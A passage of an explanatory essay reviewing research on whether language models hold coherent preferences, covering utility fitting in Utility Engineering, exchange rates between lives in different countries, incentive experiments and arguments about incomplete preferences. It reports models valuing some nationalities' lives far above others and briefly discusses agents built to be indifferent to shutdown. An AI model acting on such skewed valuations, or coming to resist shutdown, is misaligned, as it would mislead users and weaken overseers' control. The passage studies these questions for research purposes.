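Buchanan and Foster's two models would rank the portfolios in the example above differently, yet both score fairly high on most of the consistency tests. The results show that a developer can train models towards different objectives and still get mostly consistent choices. Transitivity and dynamic consistency don't favour either objective. For example, a planner that scored routes higher for taking longer and costing more would satisfy both conditions while choosing the slowest and most expensive road.

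A dominance check would catch that planner, but it would miss one that subtracted 200 points per dollar instead of two and so sent drivers on a detour of more than three hours to avoid a $1 toll.

Consistency also does not make beliefs accurate, and Yamin and colleagues note that their two measures certify only coherence. A model that assigned every event a probability of 50 per cent and then applied the cost formula would make no errors on either measure.

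Andrews accepts that coherence isn't enough and proposes adding the penalties to other training signals, which answers the objection to the proposal. But a low penalty would show only that some objective explains the answers. Someone would still have to find out what that objective is and judge whether it is acceptable.

### Beyond the training examples

Training a model on a test also makes passing it less informative, since the model may have learned only what that test rewards. Buchanan and Foster evaluated their models on menus that weren't in the training data, but those menus used the same task and the same range of returns and risks. Several of the consistency scores also measure what the training rewarded. The results show that the models learned more than a list of answers, but provide little evidence about choices that don't involve portfolios.

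Yamin and colleagues provide the best evidence so far on how well such training transfers. They excluded five of their 20 subject areas from training. They also described the same decision in eight ways, such as buying insurance, placing a bet or accepting a sure payment, and left two of these descriptions out of training each time. The remaining training data only sometimes contained a similar description.

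For models that answered without reasoning, the decision rule transferred well to new subjects. The share of decisions that contradicted the stated probability was within three percentage points of that on familiar subjects for five of the six models, and lower for the sixth. The rule transferred less well to new descriptions of the costs. When training had included nothing similar, 16 to 43 per cent of decisions contradicted the stated probability, still a smaller share than before training. The models seem to have learned a rule that works across subjects but depends partly on how the prompt presents the costs.

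The stated probabilities showed the opposite pattern. A model's estimate shifted once the costs appeared, and new descriptions increased that shift by at most 0.02, while new subjects made it two to three times as large. A developer who tested only new subjects would therefore overestimate how well the decision rule transfers, and one who tested only new descriptions would overestimate how stable the beliefs are.

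Fine-tuning the models to write out the calculation gave better results on familiar descriptions, where the three strongest models made errors in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. But on new kinds of description, it made three of the six models less consistent than their original versions were when asked to reason.

Training the models to spot missing costs also interfered with their ability to apply costs when deciding. Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text and trained the models to identify what was missing instead of deciding. Without reasoning, the untrained models recognised which costs were missing, if any, in 11 to 43 per cent of cases, and the fine-tuned models did so in 85 to 99.7 per cent. But when nothing was missing, the fine-tuned models still misapplied the costs 12 to 27 per cent of the time. Using one model to look for missing costs and another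 to make the decision gave the best overall accuracy for five of the six models.

None of these experiments included a different kind of consistency test after training. A model fine-tuned on pairs of portfolios could, for example, be given budgets to spend, or be tested on graded series of outcomes described in prose. Improvement on those tests would be better evidence that training had changed more than the model's answers to one kind of question.

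## What the tests show about coherent preferences in language models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) makes the best-known claim that language models have coherent preferences. It argues that large models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and that these become more coherent as models become more capable. Much of the later dispute is about what the paper's tests can establish.

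### A utility function for 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They tested 23 models, the newest of which, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old. Each prompt described two outcomes, asked which the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers usually asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1, and pooled the answers across both orders of the outcomes.

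The outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them. They began with a random selection of pairs and fitted a utility to each outcome. They then kept adding pairs of outcomes that had similar fitted utilities and had appeared in few comparisons.

The fitted model is Thurstone's, in which an outcome's utility is a new random draw each time, from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

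P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks x 84 per cent of the time. If both variances are 2, it picks x 69 per cent of the time.

In every pair, the outcome with the higher mean wins more than half the time, so the fitted rates satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. They can still violate the strong version. Suppose three outcomes have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 10. The first beats the second 99 per cent of the time but beats the third only 74 per cent of the time. A good fit is therefore compatible with violations like those Chawla and colleagues found.

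The researchers compared several measures of coherence with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. More capable models had fewer cycles, and the rate fell below 1 per cent of sampled triples for the largest models. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of more capable models better. These models were more decisive, with a correlation of 0.80 between average confidence and MMLU score. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a sign of completeness, but decision theory doesn't require decisiveness, because an agent that is indifferent between every pair of outcomes still has complete preferences.

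### Lotteries, lives and delays

To test expected utility, the researchers added lotteries to the list, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. The gap between the two was smaller in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.91 between capability and error in the paper's first version. The trend was similar but weaker for uncertain events with no stated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028.

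This test is stricter than von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms because the scale of the fitted utilities depends on how reliably the model chooses. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a week in Lisbon and an even chance of a week in Tokyo or nothing. It can satisfy all the axioms with utilities of 0 for nothing, 0.5 for Lisbon and 1 for Tokyo. But if it almost never picks nothing over Lisbon and quite often picks Lisbon over Tokyo, the fitted means might be 0, 3 and 4. The lottery's fitted utility would then be 3, the same as Lisbon's, but the average fitted utility of its prizes would be 2. The test would record an error although the agent maximises expected utility. A large error therefore doesn't show that a model violates the axioms, though a small one is rather impressive.

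The paper's most widely discussed results are implicit trade-offs. The researchers offered different numbers of lives saved in different countries and fitted, for each country X,

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

where N is the number of lives. Setting two of these formulas equal gives a rate of exchange. If both countries have a = 0.5 and their values of b differ by 1.15, one life in the first counts for e^(1.15/0.5) ≈ 10 in the second. The researchers report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

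Such rates are sensitive to small errors because the formula exponentiates the difference, so the direction of a large gap is more credible than its size. Utilities run from about −3 to 3, and with a = 0.5, an error of 0.35 in b doubles the rate. The first version's chart of rates between named individuals includes one of 6.4 × 10²¹, presumably because the formula extended the curve far beyond any quantity shown to the model.

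One result is in tension with the claim that coherence rises with capability. The researchers asked models to choose between $1,000 now and another sum in one to 60 months. They found that hyperbolic discounting fitted the more capable models better, while geometric discounting fitted them worse. Hyperbolic discounting can lead an agent to reverse its plans. But every question included an immediate payment, as in the experiment by Fish and colleagues, so the results don't show that these models would do so.

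### Fit and prediction

Ajayi and colleagues object that utility representations are easy to construct, a point philosophers often make. They think the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases.

The more pairs of outcomes a tester compares, the harder it is for a utility function to fit the model's answers by luck. If the tester compares 500 outcomes in a chain, the first with the second, the second with the third and so on, some utility function fits perfectly whatever the model answers, because the 499 comparisons can't form a loop. If the tester compares every pair, a perfect fit is very unlikely to happen by luck, because only about 2^3,767 of the 2^124,750 possible sets of answers match a ranking of the outcomes.

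*Utility Engineering* also answers the objection by testing the fitted utilities on comparisons left out of the fit. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated this procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and kind of outcome. Random answers would have given about 50 per cent. So a utility function captures much of the structure in the models' choices.

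That structure could still be coarse. Imagine a model that sorts outcomes into ten equally large classes, from terrible to wonderful. It always prefers the higher class and tosses a coin within a class. Two random outcomes fall in different classes 90 per cent of the time, so a fitted utility function would predict 90 + 5 = 95 per cent of its choices. A cycle needs three outcomes from the same class, which happens in one triple in a hundred, and a quarter of those triples would be cyclic. The cycle rate would be 0.25 per cent. This imaginary model would match the published figures without having any stable preference between outcomes of similar value. (The comparison assumes random pairs and triples. If the researchers' selection left more close pairs in the test, the same scores would be harder to reach.)

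The held-out pairs also consist of outcomes that appear elsewhere in the data. Predicting a choice involving an outcome the model has never ranked is harder. The ladders of Ajayi and colleagues come closer to testing this because they vary the outcomes in small steps, and the models were often inconsistent on them. The two sets of results are compatible if current models have fairly consistent preferences between very different outcomes but much less consistent preferences between similar ones.

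### Rankings that track a fact

A model's answers can be predictable without expressing preferences, as Chawla and colleagues' questions about city populations illustrate. A model that has learned the populations will give transitive answers about which city is larger, and one number per city will predict its answers about new pairs. But this wouldn't show that the model wants Chicago to be larger than Denver.

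The other tests don't remove the difficulty. A competent model asked for the average population of a city chosen by coin toss will satisfy the counterpart of the expected-utility property. Mazeika and colleagues also predicted the utilities of larger models using a probe, a simple formula fitted to a model's internal activity. But a probe might find city populations too. The probe's success shows that the network encodes a quantity that predicts its answers, but not what role that quantity plays.

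Asking "Which would you prefer?" instead of "Which is larger?" helps only if the model treats the questions differently. It may answer the preference question by estimating what most people would prefer, or what a well-behaved assistant should say. In the experiments on lives, it could often answer by picking the larger number. That can't explain differences between countries, but those could reflect how the training text describes poverty or need.

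Defenders can reply that people also get their values from what they read and hear. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models have similar utilities because they share training text, but maintain that utilities have far more structure than an ordinary bias. The defenders' reply seems right as far as it goes, since a preference learned from text would still be a preference. But unlike a belief about what people prefer, it would have some effect on the model's behaviour when the outcome depends on what the model does.

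*Utility Engineering* offers some evidence that fitted utilities predict a model's answers to open-ended questions. The researchers asked questions such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and checked whether it named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60 per cent of the time. This result cannot be an artefact of the labels "A" and "B", but the choices were hypothetical and the model gave up nothing by making them.

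### Offering a model what it prefers

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted a utility function to each model's choices among policies and among lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. Then they asked the model to write a persuasive essay, a summary of a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese. They told the model that the task was a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won.

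Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in the promised outcome, one from the top third of the model's own ranking and one from the bottom third. A panel of three language models judged which of the two resulting texts was better, in both orders and without seeing the promise. There were 75 comparisons for each combination of seven models, four tasks and four kinds of outcome, or 8,400 pairs in total. The table gives the share of decided comparisons that the first-named version won, with a 95 per cent confidence interval.

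| Comparison | Share won | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6 |
| Plea for maximum effort against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7 |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3 |

The preferred outcome produced no reliable benefit in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the plea for effort produced one in 25. A larger gap in utility didn't help, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. The plea improved on the standard prompt, so the models had room to write better, but the preferred outcome didn't beat that prompt.

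Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted preferences don't act as incentives, and that seemingly misaligned ones are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The first conclusion is well supported for these models and tasks, though the interval leaves room for a small effect. The second needs more caution. Developers train assistants to do good work regardless of who benefits, so a preference could leave the quality of that work unchanged and still affect other choices. Similarly, a conscientious translator doesn't translate better when she likes the client's charity, but she may still care about the charity and favor it when asked where to send a donation.

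The successful comparisons also resemble the main one less than they seem to. A plea for effort is an instruction, which a model can follow without wanting anything. The plea added about 17 words to an essay and 66 to a failure report, and the judges tended to favour longer texts. The tests with harmful outcomes are closer to the main comparison because they used the same competition and lowered quality. They show that a promised outcome can influence the writing, which makes it less likely that the models simply ignored the promise. But Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the result may reflect a partial refusal.

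Other behaviour does seem to follow preferences. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and their refusals, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. If a model values some lives more than others, this could affect a user who asks where to give money, even if it never changes the quality of a translation.

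*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how motivated models say they are to do a task with which of two tasks they choose and how well they perform. Even a close match between reported motivation and behavior would be hard to interpret, because the task varies. A model that reports more motivation for essays than for arithmetic may be predicting where it will do well. Zhou and Ackerman avoid this problem by keeping the task fixed.

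None of these experiments makes the model give up one outcome it prefers to get another. A stronger test would have the model choose between actions in a task with real consequences, where pursuing its preferred outcome meant accepting a worse result on another outcome it had ranked. If the exchange rates from the forced choices predicted the point at which the model switched actions, that would be much better evidence that those rates guide its actions.

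### Wording, order and indifference

A stated preference that changes with how the question is asked is a poor basis for predicting anything else. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined this problem in surveys that compare language models' values with those of different cultures. They tested whether the results reflect the model rather than the survey's design, whether agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a culture. They conclude that current surveys have significant limitations. The paper covers cultural values rather than utility functions, but in both cases it matters whether some measured preferences predict others.

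Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their utilities held up under changes in wording. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, several phrasings of the question, different labels, and versions with spelling mistakes. They also stayed stable when the questions followed long extracts from software projects. These results are good evidence that the rankings are not artefacts of one prompt.

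Two rankings of 500 varied outcomes can be highly correlated and still differ in many local details. If each new wording completely reshuffled the order within every class of the imaginary ten-class model, the correlation between two of its rankings would still be 0.99. To show whether wording affects close decisions, a tester would have to report how often it reverses them. These checks also don't include a neutral option, which the models in Mahajan and colleagues' study often chose.

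The order of the options had a larger effect. When two outcomes were close, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" in both orders and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". *Utility Engineering* interprets this as a way to express indifference when the prompt forbids saying so. In its example, GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car. In both orders, it chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Averaging over the two orders also made the fitted utilities predict held-out choices better, which the researchers call strong evidence for their interpretation.

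The example shows that an order effect can coexist with sensible preferences. The better predictions are weaker evidence, because averaging would improve them for any position bias unrelated to the outcomes. A fixed bonus for "A" would also decide the close cases and be outweighed in the others.

A third possibility is that GPT-4o has no way of comparing a car with sums in this range. If it were exactly indifferent at $3,000, it should choose the money at $3,100. Testing only three amounts can't show whether the order effect disappears that quickly or persists from, say, $2,000 to $8,000. If it persists over a wide range, that would fit either a position bonus or a gap in the model's preferences.

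### Incomplete preferences

The driver who couldn't compare a quick road with one that passes her mother's house has this kind of gap. She prefers the quick road with a 50-cent discount (A+) to the same road without it (A), but has no preference between either of these and the other road (B), so her preferences are incomplete without being confused.

A forced-choice test can make an agent with incomplete preferences look incoherent. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A, has no preference between B and either of them, and tosses a coin whenever it has no preference. In a quarter of tests it will choose A+ over A, A over B, and B over A+, which is a cycle. Repeating the questions doesn't help. The agent chooses A over B half the time and B over A+ half the time, so weak stochastic transitivity requires it to choose A over A+ at least half the time, and it never does. An equal mixture of two rankings,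 one with B first and the other with B last, does reproduce its choices. A tester who checked only weak stochastic transitivity would wrongly conclude that the agent has no stable preferences.

A group whose members can each veto a change behaves in the same way. Suppose a couple rent flat A and value three flats as follows, where A+ is the same flat with a balcony:

| Flat | First partner | Second partner |
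|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 8 |
| A+ | 6 | 6 |

Suppose two partners both prefer A+ to A but disagree about how B compares with either. If they move only when neither objects, they have no joint preference between B and the other two. Nobody can use them as a money pump, because they accept no trade that leaves either partner worse off. Describing their joint preferences takes a pair of utility functions. Some writers on AI safety therefore proposed such committees of "subagents" as a model of agents that resist exploitation without maximising a single utility function.

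An agent that resists a sure loss can still miss the best available result. Suppose the landlord offers to move the couple from A to B, and will offer A+ to whoever lives in B. The first partner vetoes the move to B. Even if they got to B, the second would veto the move to A+. They stay in A, although both would rather have A+.

### Whether agents complete their preferences

Some researchers argue from cases like this that incomplete preferences will tend not to last. Both partners would gain from a contract to accept both moves, and this can hold even if the second offer is uncertain. If that offer comes with probability 0.8, the contract gives the first partner an expected 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.4 and the second 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 6.4, compared with the 5 each has now. Once they have signed, they move from A to B whenever they can, as if they preferred B.

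The general argument allows contracts that use chance to decide between trades. A contract maximises some weighted sum of the partners' utilities if no other contract would make one partner better off without hurting the other. With equal weights, A scores 10, B scores 11 and A+ scores 12, which ranks all three flats. On this view, an agent made of subagents has a reason to make its preferences complete.

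Critics reply that a couple who know about both offers can avoid both the sure loss and the missed improvement by planning ahead, while still having no preference between A and B. They need only a rule against choosing a plan when another plan would leave them with something they prefer. This rules out staying in A, because another available plan leads to A+. They can move to B, then take A+ or stay where they are. If the landlord later offers a worse version of A, they refuse it because they have already given up A itself.

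A couple who don't foresee the second offer can't use this rule, but they also don't know they have missed anything, so they have no reason to sign a contract. In that case, someone with more foresight has to push for complete preferences, such as a developer who sets an agent's preferences before deployment. Even the developer needs to know which offers are more likely. Suppose that half the time an improved A is available only to those who chose B, and half the time an improved B is available only to those who chose A. An agent that chooses A with probability p then misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is.

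Defenders of the contracting argument answer that small decision trees leave out most of the trades a real agent might face, and that an agent rarely knows which trades it will be offered. The critics' rule can handle this uncertainty by treating a future offer as a lottery. But each choice under the rule restricts later ones, so the agent's behaviour increasingly resembles that of an agent with complete preferences. The critics accept this, but point out that the change may take a very long time if the agent first has to choose across a wide range of options.

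They also concede that an agent with a gap between A and B has no obvious reason to preserve it, because acquiring a preference either way wouldn't lead to choices that it now dislikes. This matters for proposals to build agents that have no preference about when people shut them down, and so have no reason to interfere. Those agents might need a separate safeguard to preserve the gap.

The argument applies to current language models only indirectly. A contract has to bind later choices, and a model answering separate prompts cannot do that, though training does. When developers reward a model for producing whichever of two responses people prefer, they may push it towards having a definite answer to every comparison. A complete ranking in a finished model could therefore result from its training, and gaps might remain in comparisons that training didn't cover.

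### What each condition supports

Transitivity is mainly useful for prediction. If a model's preferences over 500 outcomes are transitive, a tester can sort them with fewer than 4,000 comparisons and infer the results of the remaining 120,000 or so. The inference covers only the listed outcomes under similar wording, and the writing experiments show that the inferred preferences may not predict how well a model performs a task.

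A stable preference cycle suggests that someone could exploit the system, but only if the system makes trades, pays for them, and doesn't detect that they lead to a loss. A chatbot that states cyclic preferences in separate conversations loses nothing by doing so. For a shopping agent that spends real money, finding no cycles among hypothetical outcomes gives little assurance that it can't be exploited.

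Dominance violations are the most directly exploitable. A seller can profit in a single trade from an agent that pays $15 when an identical product costs $12, and Allouah and colleagues observed failures of this kind, mostly when the price difference was small. Passing a dominance test is evidence that the model will pick the better of two options when it sees them together and the difference is clear. It doesn't predict how the model trades one good against another, since a miser and a spendthrift would both choose the cheaper of two identical products. An agent that passes can also still make several separate choices whose combined result is worse than an available alternative.

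Neither condition shows that a single stable agent produces the answers. The clearest example comes from *Utility Engineering*, in which researchers told a model to answer as particular American politicians. The utilities it gave for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. The same weights can therefore produce very different rankings. Mazeika and colleagues can fairly reply that most users meet the default assistant, and that its ranking is stable across languages and long prompts. That supports a claim about the assistant under ordinary prompts, but not about every role the model can play.

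Dynamic consistency is the condition most relevant to stability over time. If a system carried out its plans in fresh sessions, without its earlier answers to copy, an observer could use those plans to predict its later actions, and a trader couldn't profit by charging it to change its mind and change back. This wouldn't prove that one agent was responsible, because fixed weights and similar prompts could produce the same consistency. For language models the inference is still hypothetical, since the existing experiments on delay consist of questions about payment dates, with no follow-up when a plan comes due.
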